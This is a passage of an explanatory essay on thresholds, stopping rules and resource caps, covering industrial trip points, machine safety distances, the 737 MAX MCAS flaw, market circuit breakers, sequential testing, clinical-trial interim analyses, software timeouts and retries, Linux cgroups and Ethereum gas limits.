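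A larger estimate of instrument error lowers the trip point, which is safer, but it also widens the tolerance used in testing, which can let a failing instrument pass. The standard therefore treats larger estimates as conservative for setting the trip point and smaller ones as conservative for testing. Technicians who find a channel outside its tolerance must have it evaluated before it returns to service, even if the error would have made it trip early. An early trip is safe, but the instrument is not working as expected, and its next error may make it trip late.

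All this work is worthwhile for a reactor's main protective trips. ISA says less critical trip points may not need it, and the limits in a washing machine don't.

### What happens after the trip

Crossing the trip point starts the stop, but pressure keeps rising while the sensor responds, the logic processes the signal and a valve moves. Engineers using the nuclear method allow for these delays when they set the analytical limit below the safety limit.

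Chemical plants and refineries also compare the delays with the process safety time. In the international standard IEC 61511, this is the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the protective function did not act.

Suppose pressure starts at 900 psig and a blocked outlet makes it rise by 12 psi per second towards a safety limit of 1,100 psig. The process safety time is just under 17 seconds. Pressure takes 5 seconds to reach the trip point of 960.6 psig, or nearly 8 if the instrument reads 31.4 psi low, which leaves 9 seconds to stop the rise in the worse case. If the sensor, logic and valve together take 3 seconds, pressure peaks at about 1,028 psig and the stop succeeds.

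Now suppose a different fault makes the pressure rise by 50 psi per second. The same equipment trips at the same reading, but pressure reaches 1,142 before the valve has finished closing. The trip point has to satisfy

trip point + measurement error + (rate of rise × response time) < safety limit

for the fastest fault the system is supposed to handle.

#### Keeping people far enough away

Machine designers use almost the same sum to decide how far a safety sensor should be from a blade or press. The rule is in ISO 13855. The 2010 edition, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019), gives it as

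*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

Here *S* is the minimum distance from the sensor to the hazard, and *K* is the speed at which a person approaches. *T* is the total time from detection until the machine is no longer dangerous. *C* allows for how far a hand can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it.

The standard's examples use a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when something blocks them. The curtain's resolution is the size of the smallest object it reliably detects.

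| Curtain responds in | Machine stops in | Resolution | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 60 ms | 14 mm | 180 mm |
| 30 ms | 60 ms | 30 mm | 308 mm |
| 30 ms | 250 ms | 30 mm | 576 mm |

In the first case, a hand moving at 2,000 mm per second covers 180 mm in the 90 milliseconds before the machine is safe. The coarser curtain in the second case adds 128 mm because fingers can get further through it undetected. In the third, the same hand speed would give 688 mm, but for distances above 500 mm the standard allows a walking speed of 1,600 mm per second, which gives 576 mm.

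Stopping time can increase as brakes wear. At walking speed, every extra 10 milliseconds adds 16 mm to the required distance, so a light curtain that was far enough away when it was installed may be too close a few years later. The 2010 text specifies at least ten measurements of stopping time under the worst realistic conditions.

A new edition replaced that text in November 2024. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the formula is now *S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*. *D*<sub>DS</sub> is the reaching distance, which *C* used to cover, and *Z* allows for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes. The two approach speeds have not changed. The calculation must now include any movement of the hazard itself after detection.

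Suppose a robot arm is carrying a casting at 1.5 metres per second. The sensor and controller need 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows evenly over one second in a category 1 stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres and the arm travels 0.90, so the sensor must detect the person at least 2.66 metres away, before any supplements are added. If a category 0 stop took only 0.3 seconds, the distance would be about one metre. The category 1 stop is gentler and protects the load, but it needs much more floor space.

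Neither distance protects someone who runs or trips. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) excludes running, jumping and falling, as the 2010 edition did. If people are likely to run near a machine, the designer will need a fence or a more cautious speed.

### Limiting the total as well as each action

A threshold that limits each action may not limit their combined effect. If each action changes something by at most *a*, then *n* actions can change it by up to *n* × *a*, so the total is unlimited unless *n* is limited. A cash machine that pays out at most £300 at a time also needs a daily limit, because a thief could make repeated withdrawals. Similarly, a trading firm that caps each order also needs a cap on its overall position.

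The Boeing 737 MAX had this flaw in MCAS, a part of its flight control software. MCAS acts when the aircraft's nose is too high relative to the oncoming air. It pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The US Federal Aviation Administration described the original design and its replacement in a review of the aircraft. According to the FAA (2020), the original version worked like this:

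1. A single sensor reported a high angle, and MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, a full command took about nine seconds.
2. The pilot pressed an electric trim switch to move the stabiliser back.
3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset.
4. If the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds later, MCAS issued another command, starting from wherever the stabiliser then was.

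If the sensor is stuck at a false high reading and the pilot reverses one degree after each full command, the stabiliser moves a net 1.5 degrees per cycle. After four cycles it has moved 6 degrees, although no command has exceeded its limit. The weakness was in the restart condition, which allowed MCAS to act again after any pilot correction, however brief.

False readings from one sensor led MCAS to issue repeated commands on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, and MCAS also acted on a false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, but they switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, which disabled MCAS, and landed safely.

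Boeing's tests had not covered this sequence. Indonesian investigators found that the maximum command rose to 2.5 degrees late in development, when MCAS gained a role at lower speeds (Bellamy, 2019). The safety assessment rated unintended movement as "Major", so the ways MCAS could fail received no further analysis. The simulator tests for that assessment never let MCAS move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees, according to findings listed by AirInsight. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that the tests also never included repeated activations.

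The redesign added three protections:

- MCAS compares two sensors. If they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS may act only once each time the angle rises past the threshold. Pilots can pause it, but any movement afterwards counts towards the same maximum of 2.5 degrees.
- The computer compares the stabiliser's position with its position when MCAS first acted. If the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. The limit leaves the pilots able to keep the aircraft level with the control column alone.

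The FAA doesn't expect the last protection, the position limit, ever to be needed, but it covers a gap in the second protection. "Once per event" limits each action but not their total if events can recur, for example because a faulty reading keeps crossing the threshold. The position limit is based on how far the stabiliser has moved, however many commands there have been, and that distance largely determines whether the pilots can still control the aircraft.

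Even a cumulative limit needs a rule for when it resets. The stabiliser's reference position resets after one continuous minute on autopilot, or after five continuous minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold. If a brief press of a switch could reset it, the original problem would return.

### When people know where the threshold is

Steam pressure rises at the same rate with or without a trip point, but a threshold for halting trading may itself affect share prices, because traders know the rules and can act before a halt begins. If they expect trading to halt after a 7% fall, some may sell at 6% while they still can, and buyers may wait. Both would push prices towards the threshold. Economists call this a magnet effect.

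The United States and China have both used market-wide halts, with very different results:

| | United States | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | S&P 500 | CSI 300 |
| 15-minute halt | Fall of 7%, and again at 13% | Rise or fall of 5% |
| Market closes for the day | Fall of 20% | Rise or fall of 7% |

The two shorter US halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall halted US trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The index never reached the 13% threshold, although it closed down 12% on the 16th.

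China's rule lasted four trading days. On 4 January, its first day, the index fell 5%, trading paused for 15 minutes, and the fall reached the 7% threshold within minutes of reopening. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator said the rule had produced a magnet effect and suspended it that evening.

The speed of the second fall on both days supports that explanation, but investors had other reasons to sell. The Chinese currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shanghai's main index also fell by more than 5% on 11 and 26 January, after the rule had been removed. Neither fall reached 7%, which fits a magnet effect, but these are too few days to be sure.

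Something similar happened in New York on 27 October 1997, under an older rule. A 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index, about 4.5%, paused trading for half an hour. Less than half an hour after the market reopened, the fall reached the 550-point threshold, about 7%, which ended trading for the day. As in China, the second threshold was less than three percentage points beyond the first.

Studies disagree on whether price limits for individual shares draw prices towards them. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and colleagues, 2003) studied Taiwan, where shares could not trade beyond a daily limit, and found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. *On the magnet effect of price limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit started a short auction. The results may differ because traders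 in Spain faced only a brief interruption, although the two markets also differed in other ways.

There is also a theoretical case for a magnet effect. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a market-wide halt makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it. However, a working group of US exchanges and other market participants examined March 2020 and found no significant magnet effect. Its members included the exchanges that operate the halts, and its evidence was limited because on three of the four days with halts, the index had fallen 7% at the opening or within about five minutes of it, which left traders little time to react as the threshold approached.

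A magnet effect seems most likely when a halt is long and the next threshold is close. China's rule had both problems. It also left too little room for ordinary price movements, since the index had fallen by more than 5% on several days the previous summer. The US thresholds are further from ordinary movements and further apart. Trading pauses after a 7% fall and again after a 13% fall, and the market closes after a 20% fall. Keeping the thresholds secret would remove the reason to rush to sell before a halt, but banks and investors could not plan for one.

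## Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A pressure trip can stop a process after a single reading above the limit. In many other processes, a single result is weak evidence. A factory inspector can't condemn a batch of bulbs over one faulty bulb, and a doctor can't judge a new drug by one patient. After each result, someone has to decide whether to reach a verdict or collect more evidence.

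The simplest rule is to fix the number of tests in advance, but this leads to unnecessary testing if the first 20 of 100 bulbs are all faulty. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces the alternative to a 1929 proposal by Dodge and Romig, in which an inspector would test a small sample first, and a larger one only if the quality of the batch was still in doubt.

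A more general method came out of weapons testing in the Second World War. A US Navy captain wanted a rule for ending firing trials early. The trials could take thousands of rounds, yet an experienced officer could often see within a few hundred that a new shell was much better or worse than hoped. The statisticians W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman at Columbia University took the problem to their colleague Abraham Wald. According to Wallis's account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald first suspected that such tests would be less powerful than existing ones, but he phoned a day later to say that they were more powerful and that he could construct them. Manufacturers used the method to check wartime production, and the US government kept it secret for a time. Wald set it out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

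### Wald's test

The sequential probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses, such as "this source is sound" and "this source is broken". It works like this:

1. For each possible result, work out how probable it is if the source is broken and how probable it is if the source is sound. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio.
2. Start from 1 and multiply by the likelihood ratio of each new result.
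3. If the product reaches an upper bound *B*, stop and conclude that the source is broken. If it falls to a lower bound *A*, stop and conclude that the source is sound. Otherwise, get another result.

Let α be the acceptable chance of calling a sound source broken, and β the acceptable chance of calling a broken source sound. The bounds are approximately

*B* = (1 − β)/α and *A* = β/(1 − α)

Every sequence of results that ends at the upper bound, *B*, is at least *B* times as probable with a broken source as with a sound one. Together, these sequences have a probability of 1 − β with a broken source and α with a sound one, so *B* is at most (1 − β)/α. The same argument gives the lower bound, *A*. The formulas are approximate because the last result usually takes the product past the bound instead of exactly to it.

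Suppose a program queries a data source that returns useless results 40% of the time when it is working and 98% of the time when it is broken. Each useless result multiplies the odds that the source is broken by 0.98/0.40 = 2.45. With both error rates set at 5%, the upper bound is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the lower bound is 1/19, or about 0.053.

| Useless results in a row | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|
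| 1 | 2.45 | Continue |
| 2 | 6.0 | Continue |
| 3 | 14.7 | Continue |
| 4 | 36.0 | Stop: broken |

A useful result counts for much more, because a broken source hardly ever produces one. It multiplies the product by 0.02/0.60, or one-thirtieth. If the first result is useful, the product falls to 0.033 and the test ends with the verdict "sound". If a useful result follows three useless ones, the product drops from 14.7 to 0.49, roughly where it started. The program then needs five more useless results in a row to reach the upper bound, instead of one.

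The product measures only the evidence from the queries. If one source in ten is broken, the odds that a given source is broken start at 1 to 9. Four useless results raise them to 4 to 1, which still leaves a 20% chance that the source is sound. The program should use a higher bound where breakdowns are rare.

#### What the test saves, and what it assumes

In this example the test takes an average of 2.3 queries if the source is sound and 4.2 if it is broken. A fixed-length test would need six queries every time to keep both error rates below 5%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. In many cases the sequential test needs half as many observations as a fixed-length test, or fewer, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*.

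The proof does not cover cases where the truth lies between the two hypotheses. For example, a degraded source that returns useless results 79% of the time pushes the product up about as much as down. The test is still certain to end eventually if the results are independent, so *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* goes too far in suggesting that medical researchers rarely adopted it because it could run for ever in such cases. However, the test can take longer on average than a fixed sample would, so it also needs a resource cap. A US military handbook that Wojton and colleagues quote tells planners to budget for the longest test they will allow instead of the expected length.

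Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the results are independent given the state of the source. Suppose a sound search index contains nothing about Bolivian railways. Four queries about them will all fail, but they amount to one piece of evidence, so the product should stay near 2.45 instead of reaching 36. Varying the queries helps. The program also needs a realistic estimate of how often a sound source returns useless results. If that rate is 60% instead of 40%, the chance that the first four results are all useless rises from under 3% to 13%.

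#### A source that may break later

The test as described gives one verdict on a source that doesn't change. A program that uses a source all day also needs to detect a failure partway through. A simple adaptation is to reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. In this example, any useful result before the fourth useless one triggers a reset, so the rule becomes "stop after four useless results in a row". *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule, with a count of five, to AI agents that kept querying a failed source. A count of consecutive failures suits such cases because it restarts when the source recovers.

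The 5% error rate no longer holds, however, because every restart gives a sound source another chance to look broken. On average, a sound source takes about 63 queries to produce four useless results in a row. Requiring eight in a row raises that average to about 2,500 queries, but usually wastes four more queries when the source really breaks. A program that makes thousands of queries a day should probably accept the extra waste.

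### Checking repeatedly for a favourable result

Medical trials have a similar problem if researchers analyse the data every few months and stop at the first significant result. Researchers conventionally call a difference between two treatments significant at the 5% level if equally good treatments would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. That figure assumes a single analysis at the end. Each extra analysis adds another chance of finding a significant difference between equally good treatments.

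Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect for equally spaced analyses, along with the stricter level that would bring the overall rate back to 5%:

| Number of looks | False positives if each look uses 5% | Level needed at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five separate trials would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. Five looks at one trial produce one less often because each look includes all the earlier data. But the rate rises with each additional look, and researchers who never stop looking are certain to find a significant difference eventually. Wald's test allows a look after every result because, if the first hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

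In a survey of 40 cancer trials, Pocock found that 33 had analysed their results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts that McPherson had published very similar calculations in 1974 and had urged researchers to specify the number and timing of looks at the data in the protocol.

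#### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming

Pocock's correction uses the same level at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming correction makes early stopping very difficult and leaves the final level close to 5%. For five equally spaced looks, the levels are roughly as follows:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

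The choice of correction can change whether a result counts as significant. Pocock describes a lymphoma trial with five looks at the data. By the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3.9% of the time, which is too high for Pocock's significance level but narrowly meets the O'Brien–Fleming one. Researchers therefore have to choose the correction before they see the data.

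Pocock's levels make it easier to stop early when a treatment works very well. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots from stroke patients. The trial planned to follow 690 patients and stopped after results from 174, with a *p*-value of 0.004 against a preset limit of 0.0125. An O'Brien–Fleming limit would have been far stricter at that point, so the trial would have continued and more patients would have gone without a procedure that worked. But early estimates are unstable, and a trial that stops when its results happen to look unusually good will exaggerate the benefit. For most large trials O'Brien–Fleming seems the better default, because it is strictest when there is least evidence and makes the final test only slightly stricter.

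Researchers can also stop a trial for futility, meaning that success has become unlikely. A futility stop does not increase false positives when it is the only early stop allowed, but it can end a trial of a treatment that works. Ciolino and colleagues recommend treating these limits as guidance for a monitoring board, which can also consider safety and evidence from elsewhere.

### Retrying until a test passes

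A program that generates answers until one passes a test also stops at the first favourable result. If the test sometimes accepts wrong answers, the chance of accepting one rises with the number of attempts.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that the test accepts a correct answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability *a* = τ*p*, and accepted for any reason with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). If attempts at the same task are independent, the chance of ending with a correct answer within *N* attempts is

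(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the result can never exceed *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a program solves a task in 10% of its attempts, and the test accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones:

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% |
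| 5 | 35.9% | 17.0% | 47.0% |
| 20 | 64.5% | 30.6% | 4.9% |

If a program produces nine wrong answers for every correct one and stops at the first answer that passes a test, a test that is right 95% of the time limits its accuracy to 68%, however many attempts it makes. If the program can't solve the task at all, 20 attempts still have a 64% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found results that fit this pattern in real programming tasks. Language models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, after which false passes became more likely on the harder tasks that remained.

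A second test that the program doesn't use for its retries would help considerably. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 98% of the answers that pass both tests will be correct. Independence is hard to achieve, however. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language models acting as judges, and adding another judge would help little with such answers.

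Readers also need to know how many attempts a result took, since a pass on the nineteenth attempt deserves a closer look than a pass on the first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes keeping every verdict unchanged and giving each corrected version a new identity, which preserves that history. The number of attempts also matters when rerunning an unreliable test on unchanged code. If a test passes faulty code one time in ten, ten runs have a 65% chance of at least one pass.

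### When another step costs more than it is worth

The economic rule is to stop when the expected gain from one more query or attempt is worth less than the resources it would use. Error rates don't measure those resources. If a process counts the certainty gained from further checks but not the resources they use, there will always be a reason to run another.

Suppose a correct answer is worth £50, each attempt costs £3, and a test always distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. The program's success rate is unknown, so every rate from 0 to 100% starts out equally likely. After *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). After 14 failures, another attempt is worth £50/16, or £3.13, on average, so the program should continue. After 15, another attempt is worth £2.94, less than it costs, so the program should stop. The £45 already spent is irrelevant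 because stopping will not recover it.

When the test is flawed, the calculation must include the harm from wrong answers that it accepts. In the earlier example, an attempt has a 9.5% chance of producing an accepted correct answer and a 4.5% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. If an accepted wrong answer does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as an accepted correct one does good, an attempt does more harm than good on average, even if it uses no resources.

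The rule extends to choosing what to query as well as when to stop. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) applies it to language models that differ in price, waiting time and reliability.

#### Looking only one step ahead

A rule that compares only the next step's benefit with its cost can end a process too soon. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which stopping now returns 1, stopping after one step returns 0, and stopping after two returns 2. A rule that looks one step ahead would stop at 1, although continuing for two steps would double the return. A programmer replacing an old library may face the same choice, because the first step breaks the program and the benefit comes only after the second.

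Evidence, too, is often useful only in combination. After one useless result from the data source, a second result cannot bring the product to 19. If only a verdict of "broken" would change what the program does, the second query has no value by itself, although three more queries together might be enough to decide.

Looking two steps ahead is not always enough either. The chapter also considers estimating the rate of a rare event, expected about once in a hundred observations, when each observation has a small cost. A rule that looks only one or two steps ahead would stop before the first observation, but it is worth making one observation and, if the event occurs, continuing to the forty-first.

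Looking only one step ahead can lead to stopping too early, but not to continuing too long, provided the estimates are right. When it favours stopping, stopping is safe in a process of limited length if the same comparison would favour stopping at every later step, whatever happened in between. The £50 example meets this condition because each further failure makes the next attempt less promising. The library replacement does not, so the programmer should compare the cost of the whole replacement with its benefit before starting.

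## Limits on time, retries, memory and money in software

Programmers seldom have the estimates needed to judge whether another step is worthwhile, so most software relies on fixed resource caps. For example, an online shop might handle each order by calling a stock service, which in turn queries a database. The shop's engineers limit how long each program waits for the next one and how often it retries. They also limit how much processor time, memory and money the whole system can use.

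### Timeouts

A timeout is the longest time a program (the client) waits for a reply to a request. Each unanswered request ties up memory, a network connection and often a thread, one of the limited number of tasks the client can run at once. If replies stop coming, the client can run out of threads and fail too. AWS's *REL05-BP05 Set client timeouts* (2022), guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that many software frameworks have default timeouts that are infinite or too high, so engineers need to check the default and usually replace it.

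Amazon's own engineers start from measured response times. As Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains, they choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout at the matching percentile. Suppose the stock service has these response times when it is healthy:

| Share of replies received | Within |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 ms |
| 99% | 120 ms |
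| 99.9% | 300 ms |
| 99.99% | 900 ms |

A 300 ms timeout cuts off one healthy request in 1,000. At 500 requests a second, it wrongly stops a request every two seconds, although a second attempt will nearly always succeed. A 900 ms timeout reduces this to one every 20 seconds, but when the service fails, each request holds its thread three times as long.

Some services need an extra margin in their timeouts because their response times hardly vary. If half the replies arrive within 20 ms and 99.9% within 22 ms, a 22 ms timeout cuts off only 0.1% of requests. But if every reply takes 3 ms longer, more than half the requests time out, and the retries add load to a service that was only slightly slow. A 40 ms timeout would prevent this, and callers would wait only 18 ms longer before a request timed out.

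The engineer also has to know what the timer includes. One Amazon system with a 20 ms timeout failed only right after the company deployed new software. The timer included setting up a secure connection, which took more than 20 ms but happened only on a new server's first requests. The engineers first raised the timeout, and later had each server open its connections before receiving traffic.

#### What a long timeout costs

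Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example of a timeout that is far too long. A system with 1,000 threads receives 1,000 requests a second and answers each in a tenth of a second, so it normally uses 100 threads. Then a fault leaves 5% of the requests without a reply. With a 100-second timeout, the 50 stuck requests that arrive each second would eventually occupy 5,000 threads, and the rest would need 95. With only 1,000 threads, the system can handle about a fifth of its requests.

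With a timeout of *T* seconds, the stuck requests hold 50*T* threads. The system has enough threads as long as 50*T* + 95 is no more than 1,000, so the timeout can be up to about 18 seconds. A one-second timeout would need only 145 threads and would still be ten times the normal response time.

#### Passing the deadline down

When one request leads to a chain of calls, separate timeouts can leave programs working on an answer nobody is waiting for. Google recommends setting one deadline at the start of the chain and passing the remaining time to each later call. If server A allows 30 seconds and works for 7 before calling server B, then B gets 23 seconds. If B works for 4 seconds before calling server C, C gets 19.

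Suppose instead that A allows 10 seconds, and B takes 8 of them before calling C with a fixed timeout of 20 seconds. The request then waits in C's queue for 5 seconds. A stopped waiting 3 seconds earlier, but C starts work as if it had 15 seconds left. On an overloaded system, this wasted work delays other requests that could still have succeeded. Google also recommends passing cancellations down the chain, so that C can drop the work as soon as the original request fails for any reason.

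#### When nobody knows whether the action happened

When a request times out, the caller stops waiting, but the other system may still carry out the request. If a shop asks a payment service to charge a customer £30 and gets no reply, the request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply got lost. A retry fixes the first problem, but in the second case it charges the customer twice.

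Engineers make retries safe by making operations idempotent, which means that repeating one has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a delivery address is already idempotent, but adding a charge is not. A shop can make a charge idempotent by attaching a unique order number. If the payment service receives the same number again, it returns the original result without charging again. This works only if the shop reuses the number on every retry and the payment service stores it for as long as a retry might arrive.

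### Retries

Retries are useful because many failures are brief or affect only some of a service's machines, but retrying makes an overload worse. In another Google example, a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. The client retries those a second later, while new requests keep arriving at the same rate, so the service receives 10,200 and rejects 200, then rejects 300 in the next second.

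Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose an order passes through five layers before it reaches the database, and each layer tries a failed call three times:

| Layer | Most calls it can send for one order |
|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 3 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 81 |
| 5 (calls the database) | 243 |

A database that is failing under load may therefore receive 243 calls instead of one. The Amazon article that gives this figure describes the setting as "three retries", but the arithmetic counts three attempts in total. Google counts three retries as four attempts, which gives 64 calls from three layers and would give 1,024 from five. Anyone configuring a retry limit should check whether the software counts retries or total attempts.

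The simplest remedy is to retry at only one layer. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) suggests limiting services lower in the chain to one retry or none. Retrying only at the top repeats some work that had already succeeded, such as the stock check when only the payment failed, but this waste is usually small compared with the risk of 243 calls. No layer should retry an error that will recur every time, such as a badly formed request.

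#### Retry budgets and delays

Limiting the attempts for each request doesn't limit the total. MCAS had the same weakness, which let it move the 737 MAX's stabiliser too far. If a process handles 1,000 requests a minute and all of them fail, three attempts at each make 3,000 calls a minute. Google suggests a retry budget for the whole process, such as 60 retries a minute, which would hold the total to 1,060. On an ordinary day, perhaps 2% of requests fail, and the budget easily covers the 20 or so retries a minute. Amazon's software for calling its cloud services similarly allows retries freely until they use up a reserve, and then only at a fixed rate.

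Clients should also wait longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, up to some maximum. Engineers call this exponential backoff. It doesn't help much if 1,000 clients fail at the same moment and use the same delays, because they all retry at the same time. Adding a random delay, known as jitter, spreads out the retries. If each client picks a random moment in the next ten seconds, the service receives about 100 calls a second.

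Backoff slows retries but does not end them. Once the wait reaches its maximum, each client keeps calling at that rate until the service recovers, so the client still needs a cap on attempts or total time. The cap also has to fit the deadline. With the waits above and a ten-second deadline, the fourth retry would never start, because the waits alone add up to 15 seconds.

#### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker stops all calls to a service when the service's error rate passes a threshold. During this pause, clients don't waste time on calls that will probably fail, and the service has a chance to recover. The breaker typically waits for a while, lets a trial call through, and resumes normal traffic if that call succeeds. The earlier rule of abandoning a data source after four useless results in a row is a simple circuit breaker.

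The threshold is hard to choose when only part of a service fails. Suppose the stock records are spread over four servers and one goes down, so a quarter of the calls fail. A breaker set to trip at a 20% failure rate would also block the three-quarters of calls that would have succeeded, and one set at 50% would not trip. A separate breaker for each server would solve this, if the client knows which server holds which records.

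According to the Amazon article, a breaker also makes the system difficult to test, because it switches the system abruptly between two ways of working, and it can lengthen recovery considerably. Amazon prefers to limit retries, which seems sensible for partial failures. But when a service is completely down, a retry limit still lets every request make a first attempt and wait for its timeout, which a breaker avoids.

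### Processor time and memory

Timeouts and retry limits are usually part of the program's own code, so a bug can bypass them, but the operating system can enforce limits from outside the program. On Linux, an administrator places processes in a control group, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) applies limits to the group as a whole, so a program can't get more memory by starting copies of itself. A group can contain smaller groups, but according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, these can't override the limits of the group above.

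| Setting | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `cpu.max` | Processor time in each period | The processes wait for the next period |
| `memory.high` | Memory in use | The kernel slows the processes and tries to recover memory, but doesn't kill them |
| `memory.max` | Memory in use | If the kernel can't recover enough memory, it kills one or more processes |

Suppose an administrator allows the stock service 50 ms of processor time in every 100 ms. A request that needs 60 ms of processor time runs for 50 ms, waits for 50 ms and finishes 110 ms after it started. If the client's timeout is 100 ms, the processor cap causes a spurious stop in the client. The cap limits only the rate of use, so an endless loop will run forever at half speed unless a time limit or a watchdog (a separate timer) ends it.

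Processor time becomes available again in every period, but a program keeps its memory until it releases it. Slowing a program that is short of memory may therefore only postpone the failure. The kernel's developers intended `memory.high` for cases where another program monitors usage and can either grant more memory or end the work. Usage can exceed this limit in extreme conditions, so it makes sense to set `memory.max` above it as a hard limit.

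For example, a stock service that normally uses 600 MB might have a first limit of 800 MB, which slows it down, and a hard limit of 1,000 MB. If a bug makes its memory use grow by 10 MB a minute, it will reach the first limit after 20 minutes. Someone then has about 20 more minutes to respond before it reaches the hard limit, or longer if the slowdown also slows the leak. A fault that consumes 500 MB a second would leave no time to respond, so the hard limit would have to stop it.

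By default, the kernel may kill one process in a group and leave the others running. If it kills the process that saves results, the rest may keep calculating results that are never saved. To prevent this, the administrator can tell the kernel to kill either the whole group or none of it, except for any processes with special protection.

An administrator can also freeze or kill a group by command. Freezing resembles a category 2 stop, because the processes halt where they are and can resume later. Frozen processes keep their memory, so freezing won't help a machine that has run out of memory. Killing resembles a category 0 stop, because it ends every process, including any that are just starting, without letting them save their work.

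### Metered computation

Ethereum, a blockchain, is a network of computers that all run the same programs and keep the same records. Anyone can submit a program, so a single endless loop could in principle occupy the whole network. Ethereum prevents this by charging for every operation in a unit called gas. The sender of each transaction must set a limit on the gas it may use, and pays for the gas at a price per unit.

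*Gas and fees*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, gives the main charges. Every transaction pays at least 21,000 gas before any code runs, and writing a number to a new place in permanent storage uses 22,100. Suppose a program makes two such writes, and its sender sets a limit of 50,000. Leaving out the much cheaper steps in between, the transaction goes like this:

| Step | Gas needed | Gas left |
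|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 50,000 |
| Base charge | 21,000 | 29,000 |
| First write | 22,100 | 6,900 |
| Second write | 22,100 | Not enough |

The network undoes the first write but keeps the fee for all 50,000 gas. In the documentation's pricing example, each unit of gas costs 12 gwei, or 12 billionths of an ether, the network's currency, so the failed transaction costs 0.0006 ether. With a limit of 70,000, the same program would have finished using 65,200 gas, at a cost of 0.00078 ether, and the network would have refunded the other 4,800 units.

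Ethereum charges for failed work because the computers on the network did carry out the first write. If failures were free, an attacker could keep submitting endless loops. Undoing the changes protects the shared records from half-finished work, and Ethereum can do this because everything a program changes is in those records.

*Computation And Turing-Completeness*, a section of Ethereum's founding white paper, describes the halting problem and presents the compulsory limit as the solution. Like the falling sum in the proof about Euclid's method, the remaining gas decreases with every operation that lets the program continue. A transaction with a limit of 50,000 gas can run at most 29,000 operations after the base charge, whatever its code does, so the network doesn't need to predict whether the program would finish.

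### Money

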